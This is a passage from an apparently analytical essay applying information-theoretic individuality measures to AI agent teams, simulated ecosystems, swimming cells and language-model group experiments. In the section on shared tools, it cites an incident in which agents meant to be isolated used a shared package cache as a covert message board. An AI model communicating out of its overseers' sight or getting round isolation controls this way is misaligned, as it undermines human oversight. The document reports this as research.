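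The shared board also raises both A* and A, but by less, and leaves the colonial score above the organismal one. An observer can predict the board's next entry from the team's present state only in rounds when nobody else writes, so knowing which rounds those are improves the prediction. This assumes the observer records when people are about to write and what they will write. Without that record, their edits count as noise, A falls to the same value as A*, and nC is 0, so the team would look independent of the people who use its board.

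People can also control a team without writing much. Symphony stops an agent when its ticket changes to a status that means work should stop. The agents in *Instant Software Factories* (2026), which coordinate through a board of issues and proposed code changes, check a stop switch before every write. Like reliable servers, an unused switch does not show up in the scores, even though it could halt the whole team.

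Including the search tool raises only A*, from 0 to 1. A and nC do not change, just as they did not when the lead's boundary widened to include the worker and its reports. Other read-only tools can affect the scores differently. Carlini's agents, for example, could compare their work with that of GCC, an established compiler. If such a tool never changes, it adds nothing to any score, just as fixed weights add nothing. A team that only copies a slowly changing reference page is another example of the memoryless follower.

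Developers often decide which of these cases applies. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives an example with one store that all of an organisation's agents can read but not change, and a separate store for each user that agents can read and write. Only the user stores can come to hold a team's own past, because the team can't write to the organisation's store, however much it relies on it.

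### A tool that many teams use

*Conversable Complexity* suggests that a candidate individual could be spread across a model's weights, its memory and its tools. It also describes a common pool where agents add tools for others to use and recombine. If several teams depend on the same tool, however, it is less clear which team the tool belongs to.

Suppose two teams follow the same file, so that S₁′ = S₁ xor R and S₂′ = S₂ xor R. There are three cases. If neither team writes, the entry stays the same (R′ = R). If only the first team writes, it records its current activity, as before (R′ = S₁). If both write, the new entry combines the old one with both teams' activities (R′ = R xor S₁ xor S₂). Each cell gives A*, A and nC in that order.

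| Who writes to the file | First team and file | Second team and file | Both teams and file |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| first team only | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| both | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |

When neither team writes to the file, it passes the boundary test for both. Each team scores 2 bits of A* with the file, but the two teams and the file together score 3 rather than 4, because adding the separate scores counts the file twice. The two candidates overlap without either containing the other, unlike a cell and the body it belongs to, so an observer who wants to count individuals needs a further rule for the file.

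When only the first team writes to the file, its nC falls to 0 if its boundary includes the file. The second team's nC stays at 1 even with the file included, because the next entry comes from a team outside its boundary. This is true even if the second team depends on the file just as much as the first.

When both teams write to the file, neither team is closed, even if the file is counted as part of it. Only a boundary around both teams and the file brings nC to 0, and it also raises A* per bit from 0.5 to 1, so the best candidate is the two teams together. This can happen even if the teams do not know about each other and nobody intended the file as a means of communication. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared cache of software packages as a message board.

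A tool with thousands of users, such as a public code repository, is a harder case. The boundary could in principle grow to include every team that writes to the tool, but an observer studying one team will rarely have records of the others, and their combined edits may be as unpredictable as the random entries in the first table. Including such a tool still adds to the team's A*, but the team has little control over the next entry.

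## Measurements in simulated ecosystems and living cells

The scores for the three agent designs were calculated from assumed rules. An observer of a working group doesn't know the rules and has to estimate the probabilities from records, which can introduce errors. Rajpal and colleagues made such estimates for groups of species in a simulated ecosystem, and Ikegami and colleagues made them for cells swimming among sister cells.

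### Species that depend on one another

Rajpal and colleagues used the Tangled Nature model, in which every organism has a ten-bit genome. Organisms with the same genome form one species, so there are 1,024 possible species. The simulation allows each possible interaction with a probability of 0.25 and gives each allowed interaction a random strength between −1 and 1. It chooses the strength in each direction separately, so two species can help each other, harm each other, or live as predator and prey.

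At each step the simulation picks an organism at random and kills it with a probability of 0.2. It then picks another, which produces one offspring with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴴ), where

H = 33 × (average effect of the other species, weighted by their populations) − N/143

and N is the total population. The first term favours species that live among others that help them, and the second limits crowding. With no interactions, births and deaths would balance at about 198 organisms. Each bit of the offspring's genome may flip, with a probability called the mutation rate. At a rate of 0.01, about 10% of offspring belong to a different species from their parent, and at 0.05 about 40% do.

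At low mutation rates the same few species persist for long periods. Eventually a mutant appears that harms them, some die out, and the ecosystem goes through a disordered period until another set of species settles. Higher mutation rates lengthen the disordered periods.

For each mutation rate, Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations each, from different starting conditions. They treated the populations of 1 to 15 species as the system, estimated A* from one generation to the next, and divided it by the number of species.

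| Mutation rate | Ecosystem | Group size with the highest score per species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.03 | long stable periods | 5 or 6 |
| 0.04 | stable periods, greatest diversity | 3 |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | disordered for half the time or more | 1 |
| above about 0.05 | no stable periods | none, since all scores fall to 0 |

At rates below 0.04, groups of 3 to 9 species scored higher per species than single species. As the rate approached 0.05, the score of six-species groups fell while that of single species rose to its peak, which Rajpal and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between persisting together and persisting alone. Above 0.05, species die out so quickly that their present populations provide no information about their future ones.

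To test whether the pattern of interactions produced the groups, Rajpal and colleagues also ran a neutral version in which every species affects every other with the same weight. No groups larger than pairs stood out. In the ordinary version, the high-scoring groups of six had lopsided interactions, with a marked predator-prey relationship. They call these groups "cooperating species", but a predator and its prey can also make each other's numbers predictable, so a high A* does not show that the members benefit one another.

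Rajpal and colleagues also infer that selection acts on whole groups, in the sense that arrangements that hold together remain while others disappear. The scores show that groups held together, but not that any group outlasted its rivals because it did so. Rajpal and colleagues say that more focused studies would have to test the biological interpretations.

### Dividing by group size

Adding a member to a group never lowers its A*, so comparing groups of different sizes requires a correction. One correction is to divide A* by the number of members, K. The result stays the same as K grows if the members are independent and equally predictable, and falls in proportion to 1/K if they all duplicate one another. It rises above the single-member average if the members carry more information together than separately, as in a swarm whose copies determine one another's next states.

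A common cause can also produce a small excess, as it did for the two copies that misread the same input. In the ecosystem, the total population is a common cause because it affects every species through the crowding term. If the neutral version kept that term, its species also shared this cause, yet no groups larger than pairs stood out.

Dividing by K also means that a new member raises the score only if it adds more than the group's average. Suppose six species have an A* of 3 bits, or 0.5 per species. A seventh that adds 0.4 bits lowers the score to 0.486, even if it adds them by interacting with the others. An unrelated but very predictable species that adds 0.9 bits raises it to 0.557, so the bystander problem remains. Requiring a group to predict itself better than any of its parts guards against this problem. However, Rajpal and colleagues compare the average group of each size with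 the average single species, which does not test whether any particular group meets the requirement.

They also give a statistical reason for dividing by group size, since estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when there are many variables. Their Gaussian estimator assumes that the populations follow bell curves. If present and future populations were unrelated, an uncorrected estimator of this kind would still give about 0.72K²/n bits on average from n runs with K species. Dividing by K leaves 0.72K/n, which still grows with the group. With 10,000 runs, this is only 0.001 bits per species for a group of 15, and a bias that grows with size cannot explain a peak at five or six. For a six-agent team, it would be 0.04 bits per agent with 100 runs and more than 0.2 with 20 runs, even if a single number described each agent.

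A Gaussian estimator also captures only linear relationships. It would give the lamp with the push-button a score of 0 on all three measures, because neither the lamp's state nor the button is correlated with the lamp's next state. For groups whose members combine what they read with what they already hold, the estimator could miss most of the colonial score.

### Transfer entropy and the environment's influence

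Both studies use transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It measures how much the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. When the past is limited to the current step, the transfer entropy from the environment to the system is I(S′;E|S), which equals nC. Existing software for transfer entropy can therefore calculate environmental determination.

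Transfer entropy from the system to its environment, I(E′;S|E), measures how much the system's state helps predict the environment's next state. None of the three measures of individuality includes it, although it would help distinguish a team that writes to a shared file from one that only reads it.

In the ecosystem, nC was much weaker than A*. For single species, most information flowed in from the environment. This flow decreased as the mutation rate rose, then peaked just before the 0.05 threshold. For groups of six, information flowed in both directions, almost equally near the threshold. Both A* and nC therefore peaked just before the threshold for single species, while the groups lost most of their A* but kept some nC.

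Species may be sensitive to one another even when nC is low, because reducing the environment to its total population hides some influences and the Gaussian estimator misses nonlinear ones. The neutral version gives better evidence about sensitivity, because changing the interactions removed the larger groups.

An earlier paper on the model, *Tangled Nature* (2018), used transfer entropy between individual organisms and their group to test whether selection acts on groups. Information flowing from the group to its members would suggest that it does. In the early stable periods, information flowed mostly from the members to the group. However, a common cause affecting both the members and the group could produce a flow in either direction.

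### Cells among their sisters

Ikegami and colleagues studied *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled organism that swims and reproduces by dividing. They placed cells in round chambers 0.8 millimetres wide and about 0.015 millimetres deep. In each of seven series, they filmed one founder and its descendants at ten frames a second, up to the eight-cell stage. Each series contained 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 cells, so they tracked 105 in all. The seven founders had no siblings, which left 98 cells for sibling comparisons.

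They described each cell by its energy of motion, half the square of its speed. The system S was one cell's energy, and the environment E was the average energy of its siblings, the other cells in the chamber, at the same moment. They divided each cell's life into three phases and classified the cell in each phase. A cell counted as *independent* if its energy carried no detectable information about its siblings' average. Otherwise it counted as *coupled* if its NTIC, the difference between A* and A, was clearly positive, and as *closed* if it was not.

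| Phase of the cell's life | Coupled | Closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| last | 75% | 13% | 10% |

Most of the remaining middle-phase cells gave contradictory test results, which Ikegami and colleagues attribute to noise.

In the middle phase, a cell's present energy gave an average of 0.94 bits of information about its next energy, and its siblings' average energy gave 0.05 bits. For all 98 cells, the cell's own energy was the better predictor. The average NTIC was about 0.03 bits, so the average colonial score, A, is about 0.94 − 0.03 = 0.91 bits, and nC is about 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 bits.

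The middle-phase cells therefore score high on organismal and colonial individuality and very low on environmental determination. The siblings give only 0.05 bits, so under any decomposition without negative parts, at most 0.05 bits can be shared and at least 0.89 bits must be unique to the cell. Some of this may be only because a cell's speed changes little between frames.

### Two meanings of closure

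Ikegami and colleagues call a cell closed when its NTIC is near 0, although its siblings' energy still carries information about it. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) restates an older definition from Bertschinger's 2006 work, under which a system is instead closed when nC is 0, and non-trivially closed when NTIC is also positive.

| | nC = 0 | nC above 0 |
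|---|---|---|
| NTIC above 0 | older: non-trivially closed; Ikegami and colleagues: coupled | older: not closed; Ikegami and colleagues: coupled |
| NTIC = 0 | older: trivially closed; Ikegami and colleagues: independent | older: not closed; Ikegami and colleagues: closed |

A cell that is closed in the new sense cannot be closed in the older one, because its siblings must carry information about its future that the cell itself does not. The clearest cases of non-trivial closure in the older sense count as "coupled" in the new one.

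Ikegami and colleagues chose their definition deliberately. They argue that a system with an nC of 0 is closed because it is isolated, whereas a real agent has "situated autonomy", meaning that it stays open to influence and keeps its own dynamics. But a system can have an nC of 0 without being isolated, as with the agent that rereads a ticket board. Chang and colleagues add that a system can be closed even when its environment drives it completely, if it copies a process that is itself closed.

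Ikegami and colleagues conclude that the signature of situated autonomy is an NTIC near 0 together with information from the siblings about the cell's next state. A bit that copies a random environment at every step also meets this new definition, even though it keeps nothing from its own previous state. Its NTIC is 0, and the environment provides one full bit of information about its next state. The cells differ from this bit because each predicts its own future better than its siblings do, but this was checked separately and is not part of the definition.

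They also claim that closure in their sense guarantees complementary information under any decomposition rule. This is true under the rule they adopt, minimum mutual information, because it counts all the information the siblings carry about the cell's future as shared, and an NTIC of 0 then requires an equal amount of complementary information. Other rules could assign all of that information to the siblings alone. For example, the two-bit system with one private bit and one copied bit has an NTIC of 0 and no plausible complementary information.

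### Testing against shuffled data

The classification depends on whether small scores differ significantly from 0. To test this, Ikegami and colleagues used surrogate data, in which the link under test is removed. For each cell, they kept its own series, shuffled its siblings' series 50 times, and recalculated the scores. They counted a real score as significant if it exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones. Only two or three of the 50 shuffled scores lie above that threshold, so the threshold itself is uncertain.

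For NTIC, the cells' thresholds lay between 0.022 and 0.048 bits, close to the middle-phase average of 0.03. Many "coupled" cells therefore differ from "closed" ones by only a few hundredths of a bit, whereas self-prediction was 0.94 bits. A cell that scores below its threshold may also still have a true NTIC above 0. Ikegami and colleagues report that middle-phase NTIC stayed close to 0 when they averaged the energy over longer intervals, but their figures rise from about 0.03 for single frames to 0.12 for blocks of ten frames. That is as high as the single-frame average for the last phase, in which 75% of cells counted as coupled.

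A more serious problem is that shuffling assumes the values could have come in any order, whereas a cell swimming fast now will probably be swimming fast in the next frame. Two unrelated series that each change gradually often rise and fall together for a while by chance, and their shuffled versions do not. In *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, Yuan and Shou (2022) simulated pairs of island populations that had no effect on each other. A shuffle test that should have raised a false alarm in 5% of cases did so in 30% to 92%. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) reports the same kind of inflation for Granger causality, which is closely related to transfer entropy.

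This could affect the results for the cells. Suppose a cell's energy and its siblings' average are unrelated, and each is a simple bell-curve series with 0.94 bits of self-prediction. By a rough calculation, a shuffle test based on their correlation would still find a link in about 44% of cases. Ikegami and colleagues used a different estimator, so this calculation does not correct their results. But about 65% of middle-phase cells were counted as coupled or closed, and an unknown share of these may belong with the independent cells.

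In the early and last phases, the cell cycle is another common cause of the sisters' movements. Cells swim slowly just after dividing and just before dividing again, and sisters divide at about the same time. Their speeds would therefore rise and fall together even if neither affected the other, which could explain much of the coupling in both phases. Ikegami and colleagues exclude these phases from their study of inheritance because of the changes in speed, but include them in their account of how coupling is replaced by closure and then returns.

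Drift of this kind can also mislead tests on artificial agents. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained simple learning agents to play two games, and the agents explored less as training went on. When they paired agents from separate runs, which had never interacted, a shuffle test on transfer entropy falsely indicated influence in 100.00% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other. Shifting one series in time instead of shuffling it hardly helped. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time reduced the false positive rate to 5.25% and 5.50%, but the rate was still 9.80% in a version with four learners.

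Shuffling within blocks preserves a slow trend but destroys the order of neighbouring moments. *infomeasure-rs* (2026), which documents a software library for these measures, describes a method that instead shuffles whole blocks of the series and leaves their contents in order. This destroys the slow trend but preserves the similarity between neighbouring moments if the blocks are long enough. The cells have both a trend and gradual changes, so neither method alone is enough.

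When there are many independent trials, Yuan and Shou recommend comparing pairs from the same trial with pairs from different trials. An observer could pair each cell with the average of the siblings in another chamber at the same point in the cell cycle. Such pairs have the same rhythm of division but cannot affect one another. Ikegami and colleagues report no such comparison, and seven series would allow only a coarse one.

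### Does the community create individuals?

Ikegami and colleagues' main claim, which they call Community First Theory, is that a collective forms first and individual cells acquire their own identities from it. The chief evidence is that closed cells resembled their parents less than coupled cells did. They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the middle-phase energy distributions of parent and daughter, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.173 for 37 coupled cells, 0.221 for 27 independent cells and 0.276 for 26 closed cells.

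The paper describes the overall difference between the three classes as significant, but the test gave p = 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Of the three pairwise comparisons, only coupled versus closed was significant (p = 0.041 after correction). If one closed cell and one coupled cell are picked at random, the closed cell differs more from its parent 68% of the time.

These tests treat the cells as independent, although sisters share a parent and all the cells in a series share a chamber. The results are less convincing when separated by series. In two of the seven series, closed cells diverged far more than coupled ones, by 0.345 and 0.168. Without those two, which contain nine of the closed cells, the overall gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03. Divergence also fell with each generation, from 0.313 in the founders' daughters to 0.197 in the last generation, and in one of the two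 influential series the founder was very unlike its daughters. If closed cells were more common in early generations, this decline alone could produce part of the gap. Communities with more closed cells in the last generation also tended to have more divergence, but with only seven series this could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

Even a firm difference would not establish which way the influence runs. A daughter that happens to swim unlike its parent may for that reason be less in step with its sisters. Adding or removing siblings, or comparing crowded cells with solitary ones, would test whether the community causes the divergence, but Ikegami and colleagues did neither.

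The order of events does not support the theory either. Every series began with a lone founder, before there was any community. The early, middle and last phases are phases of each cell's life, so the change from coupled to closed and partly back recurs in every generation and does not follow the community's growth. Ikegami and colleagues also write that the community determines the individual in the coupled state. But in the middle phase, even a coupled cell's own state predicted its future better than its siblings' states did. The early phase fits the claim better, since an NTIC of about 0.51 bits means the siblings provided at least that much information, but the cells' shared rhythm of division is a plausible explanation.

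### From species and cells to agents

Ikegami and colleagues suggest testing these measures on networks of language-model agents, because the histories of the agents and their surroundings are directly accessible. Even with a complete record, an observer must still choose which variable to use. Both studies reduced each member to one number, a population or an energy. An agent's context is a long text, which could be reduced to its length, its topic, the subtask it names or the answer it favours. Each choice could give a different score. A team might be predictable in how much its agents write but unpredictable in what they conclude, just as a cell might keep a steady speed while changing direction.

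The numbers from the ecosystem do not apply to groups of AI agents. Groups of five or six scored best because species reproduced, mutated and affected one another with random strengths, and fixed copies of a model do none of this. The best size would probably differ even in another ecosystem. The cells' phases do not apply either, because they follow a cycle of growth and division that agents do not have.

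A job usually moves from planning through execution to checking, so all the agents in a group may change what they do at about the same time because the work has reached a new stage. An observer who shuffles one agent's record could mistake this for influence. Comparing trials works better for agents than it did for the cells, since an experimenter can run the same task many times. The observer can pair an agent with its teammates from another run, matched by stage of the job, and see whether its real teammates predict its behavior better. If the runs share a file or a random seed, even this comparison won't isolate what the agents contribute to one another.

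## Experiments with and field records of language-model groups

Experimenters can avoid the changing stages of a job by giving a group one simple task that stays the same throughout. Riedl used a guessing game and then searched the guesses for signs that the agents formed an integrated collective.

### A guessing game for ten agents

Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Each agent's next prompt lists that agent's earlier guesses and their results. Robert Goldstone and colleagues designed the game for people, who solve it by settling into different roles.

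Identical agents do badly when their guesses must add up to a target number. Suppose the target is 123 and ten agents all search by halving the remaining range. They each guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13, for sums of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 130. After that, they can only alternate between 12, which is too low, and 13, which is too high. To win, three agents would have to guess 13 while the other seven guess 12. When Riedl simulated agents that follow the halving rule exactly, they won only if the target was divisible by the size of the group.

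For the main experiment he used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in groups of ten, with 200 groups for each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving.
- The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the persona and also told the agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

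He chose ten agents because the game gets harder as groups grow. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the odds by about 50%. This may be because randomness helps identical agents stop making identical guesses.

In the main experiment, the three prompts changed how the guesses related to one another but did not lead to significantly different success rates.

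### Three tests of the whole against its parts

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and recorded only whether the result was relatively high or low. He also recorded only whether the group error V, the difference between the sum of the guesses and the target, was relatively high or low. He then applied three tests.

The *emergence capacity* test takes two agents at a time. It measures the information that their current guesses give about both of their next guesses, counting only what the two current guesses reveal together and neither reveals alone. Riedl calls this synergy. A group's score is the median over all pairs.

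The *practical criterion* compares the group error with the separate guesses X₁ to X₁₀ as predictors of the next error V′:

I(V′;V) − [I(V′;X₁) + … + I(V′;X₁₀)].

A positive score means the present error predicts the next one better than the agents' separate contributions added together. A negative score is inconclusive, because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times.

The *coalition test* measures how much information any three agents' guesses together give about the group's next error (I₃), and how much of that information is lost if only the most informative pair of the three is used (G₃).

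Any of these scores can be above 0 by chance, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled data. In one shuffle he swapped guesses between agents within each round, which removes any lasting differences between the agents. In another he shuffled the rounds in blocks of two, which removes most of the order in time. He also used the simulated halving agents as a baseline, to see what remains after discounting the effect of all agents following the same feedback.

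### What the tests found

The p-values in the table are for the hypothesis that the typical score is above 0 after correction for bias.

| | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, p | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy in three bins, time trend removed, p | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
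| Pairwise synergy in three bins, halving agents as baseline, p | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Information from three agents about the next error (I₃), p | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The practical criterion was positive under all three prompts, but the effect was small, with a median of 0.07 bits after time trends were removed. Only about 3.5% of individual groups showed a significant effect at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce, so the evidence comes from a slight shift across hundreds of groups.

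Whether the groups showed pairwise synergy depends on the comparison. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins and removed a linear trend, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the third condition did not. When he used the halving agents as the baseline, only the third condition did. Riedl gives more weight to the second comparison because it discounts coordination that comes only from following the feedback. In support of it, when he applied the practical criterion to just the first ten rounds, again only the third condition passed (p = 0.028). Still, the evidence for synergy in any one condition is weaker than its p-value alone would indicate, because two reasonable baselines led to opposite conclusions about the same groups.

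The result for I₃ is much clearer. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only when the prompt told agents to think about the others. The three guesses together predicted it no better than the best pair of them, which suggests alignment more than complementary roles. Riedl proposes that the agents adjust to the group's feedback, the one signal they all receive, because they cannot observe one another.

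The agents also came to differ in how high they guessed or how fast they adjusted. These differences were more common with personas than without, and most common under the third prompt. Which personas a group had did not matter. Some agents used their personas in their reasoning, and one justified guessing the midpoint by citing its persona's experience of herding cattle.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both succeeded more often (p = 0.014). Riedl also tested whether the third prompt helped groups by increasing their synergy, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

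He repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success: persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success: think about others | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Groups whose agents differed: plain | 86% | 68% | 64% | 89% |
| Groups whose agents differed: persona | 92% | 77% | 77% | 94% |
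| Groups whose agents differed: think about others | 80% | 86% | 86% | 97% |

Every model did better with personas than without. The instruction to think about others added to this only for Llama 70B, and only by two percentage points. The smallest model rarely won, although its agents differed in at least 80% of groups, so differences help only if they fit together. (Lost games also last longer, which makes differences easier to detect.)

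Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got stuck when the feedback contradicted its search. It would work out that 8 was too low and 9 too high, reread the instructions and start again. Riedl fixed this by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once. The fix also makes the next guess easier to predict from the last, which matters for calculating A* from these games. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may play differently.

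### Synergy needs differences

Riedl and Rosas conclude from results like these that two parts that are always in the same state can only be redundant, because each provides the same information. Synergy requires parts that differ in function or in the context they work from. Riedl and Rosas suggest creating such differences through personas, a division of labour and limited views of the task. They add that synergy can disappear when a single part fails, whereas redundant information survives.

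The principle follows from the definitions if "the same" refers to states. Agents of identical design can still be synergistic if their states differ, because two copies with independent bits can jointly determine the group's next move in the way the lamp and its button do. Riedl's plain groups had identical agents and prompts, yet 37% of them showed pairwise synergy, presumably because random sampling made the guesses differ. In a swarm of copies, then, the agents' contexts have to differ, but their weights can be the same.

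Riedl and Rosas call a group's behaviour emergent only if the group carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. The theory of individuality involves no task and does not require synergy between members. For example, two copies that keep separate notes have a joint A* of 2 bits, although neither contributes to what the other does.

### Inside the group and across its boundary

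Synergy between agents is the same kind of quantity as the complementary information in A and nC, but it comes from two members of a group rather than from a candidate individual and its environment.

For example, the lead agent's next plan depends on its present plan and its worker's report together. If the boundary encloses only the lead, the worker is part of the environment, and the bit that the plan and report provide together is complementary information that counts towards A and nC. If the boundary encloses both agents, the same bit is synergy between members and counts towards the pair's A*. None of it is then complementary information between the pair and its surroundings.

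The two approaches can also give opposite results for the same group. While the ten halving agents alternate for ever between 12 and 13, either their current guesses or the feedback alone is enough to predict their next guesses perfectly. In a record of that phase, the group therefore has an A* of 1 bit, while A and nC are both 0. This is the organismal pattern, in which the group and its environment share all the information. The group's organismal score is high even though it has stopped making progress. On Riedl's practical criterion, the group scores 1 − 10 = −9, because each of the ten agents supplies the same bit. Its pairwise synergy is 0.

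Riedl's pairwise test contains one of the three measures, A*. For a pair of agents, A* is the total information that their present guesses give about their next guesses. Riedl decomposes this total but reports only the synergistic part, which depends on the disputed rule for splitting information.

Under both of the rules Riedl uses, unrelated agents can appear to have synergy. Suppose two agents each keep a private bit that survives a round with probability 0.9. Their joint A* is 1.062 bits. Because each agent contributes half of this, both rules count 0.531 bits as redundancy and 0.531 as synergy. Shuffling may not expose the error. If both agents' records are shuffled together in blocks of two, half of the steps keep their order and the apparent synergy falls only to 0.144 bits. The unrelated pair therefore scores nearly 0.4 bits above its shuffled records and passes the test. Riedl's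 appendix describes this shuffle, but his main text describes one that shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another. That version would expose the error, because an unrelated pair scores the same before and after the shift.

### The data still needed for A*, A and nC

An analyst could compute all three scores for pairs of agents in Riedl's games by including the feedback as the environment. A pair's nC would then be how much knowing "too high" or "too low" improves a prediction of the two agents' next guesses, and A would be how much their present guesses improve that prediction for an observer who already knows the feedback. The other eight agents would also be part of the environment, though they affect the pair only through the feedback.

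An agent's guesses do not describe its whole state, however, because its prompt also contains the results of earlier rounds, which affect later guesses. A better variable would be the range of numbers that the agent's history still leaves open. For the whole group, even the high-or-low version of the data has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states, far too many for 200 games.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger data set, from simulations of about 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents, that debated a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. In each round, every agent voted for one of two answers and sent a short message to its neighbours in a fixed network. The agents received only the question, an unchanging persona and the latest messages, so they did not see their own earlier votes.

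This design determines some of the scores before any data are collected. For one agent with a fixed persona and question, A must be 0 if the environment includes the full text of the incoming messages, because nothing else from the past reaches the agent. For a whole community, nC must be 0 because nothing enters from outside. The community's A* has to be estimated from data, and it depends on how the debates end. It is 0 if every run of the same debate ends in the same consensus, because the final votes then have no entropy. It is 1 bit if half of the runs end with everybody on one side and half with everybody on the other.

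El and colleagues ran each combination of model, question and network only four times, which gives 32 transitions. Pooling different questions would supply more data, but A* would then include any information the votes carry about which question the group was discussing. A fitted model like theirs would probably work better. In it, the probability of a vote depends on the agent's persona, its neighbours' opinions and the question. Their model resembles the two-unit model, with the persona and question replacing the constant bias δ and the neighbours replacing the environment's pull β. It predicted votes on new questions and in new kinds of network better than the standard alternatives they tried. The scores can be calculated from such a model's probabilities, as they were for the toy models of the three designs.

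### Identical agents that came to differ

Before their study of cells appeared, members of Ikegami's group had applied the community-first idea to language models. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran the same small model, Llama 2, and started without personalities or memories, so only their names and positions differed. At each of 100 steps, every agent messaged any agents within five squares, updated a summary of its situation and chose a move.

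The agents' summaries diverged, while messages within each cluster converged on the same topics. Agents began to mention caves, hills, trees and treasure, none of which existed on the grid, and these inventions spread through the clusters. One agent introduced three hashtags at the first step, and its cluster was still using them at step 34. Nine of the ten agents had the same type on a Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire at the start, but by the end the group had five types.

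The personality result is weaker than it looks. On three of the four scales, the agents started near the midpoint, where changing a few answers is enough to change the type. Takata and colleagues also ran the simulation with no messages between agents. Fewer types appeared, which supports a role for interaction. But the most common final type still differed from the one nearly all the agents had started with, so agents also change type without exchanging messages. The range of the messages had a clearer effect on movement. Agents often chose to stay where they were when they could exchange messages, and rarely did when they could not. Because the experimenters set the range, this is evidence that it influenced movement, not just that the two were correlated.

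In the information theory, being an individual is different from being unlike one's neighbours. Ten agents with ten different personalities would each have an A* of 0 if those personalities changed completely at every step. The simulation still suits the theory well, because an agent's prompt contains only its name, position, summary and the messages it has just received. If S is the summary and position, and E is the messages, the agent has no hidden memory outside S and E.

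### Six agents that live by their files

In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a later project by members of the same group, six agents ran on the real internet for about twelve weeks with their own budgets, websites and social-media accounts and no assigned task. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that wakes an agent on a schedule. The language model retains no memory between sessions, so at each waking the software loads text files that describe who the agent is and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files for its next session. After a period in which constant waking used up most of its daily budget, the first agent rewrote its file around the message "To the next self who wakes up: good morning."

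These agents resemble the team whose members start every session from a shared repository, except that each agent has its own files. Here too, an agent looks environmentally determined unless its boundary is drawn to include the files. The agents also relied on their stored memory when they devised a way to vouch for one another's continuity by signing short fingerprints of one another's memory.

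Masumori and colleagues tested whether the agents became distinct from one another. They converted the agents' texts into vectors that represent meaning and measured how well the vectors separated by agent. For text the agents produced without a prompting message, separation rose from near 0 in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. In conversation on Discord, a chat service, separation stayed near 0.

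The researchers also changed the agents' setup over the same weeks. In late April they removed a standing instruction that the agent had no independent goals, and told the agents that they were artificial life. In May they introduced an allowance of 15 dollars a day, and they kept adding components throughout. They describe the study as observational and acknowledge that they cannot separate emergence from the reframing of the agents as artificial life. The agents also ran on four models from three companies. Two agents used the same Claude model and two used the same Gemini model, so a comparison within those pairs would hold the model constant.

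Masumori and colleagues also report that spontaneous messages came to dominate, where "spontaneous" means that nobody had written to the agents in the previous 15 minutes. This does not imply a low nC, because an agent can still respond to a web page, a budget warning or an hour-old message. An analyst could calculate the scores directly from their logs, which contain the sessions, memory files, messages and history of changes. The calculation could take one waking as the time step and compare the scores with and without the memory files.

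### Moltbook and the limits of watching

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post, launched in January 2026 and had over 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,438 posts from the site's first days, together with the comments and replies. They found a sparse network in which a few agents received much of the attention and few exchanges went both ways. The agents often wrote about identity and consciousness.

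Low reciprocity counts against the idea that pairs of agents were closely coupled. But an agent can read a post and act on it without replying, and replies may reflect a topic that everyone is discussing rather than coupling between the two agents. The data also leave out most of each agent's state, including its owner's instructions and any private files. Moltbook grew up around OpenClaw and similar software, so many of its agents probably relied on private files like those in OpenLife. A* calculated from the posts would measure only the agents' public output, and would not show whether regularity in that output came from an agent, its files or its owner. An agent's statements about having a self do not help, since text about selfhood can be as predictable or unpredictable as any other text.

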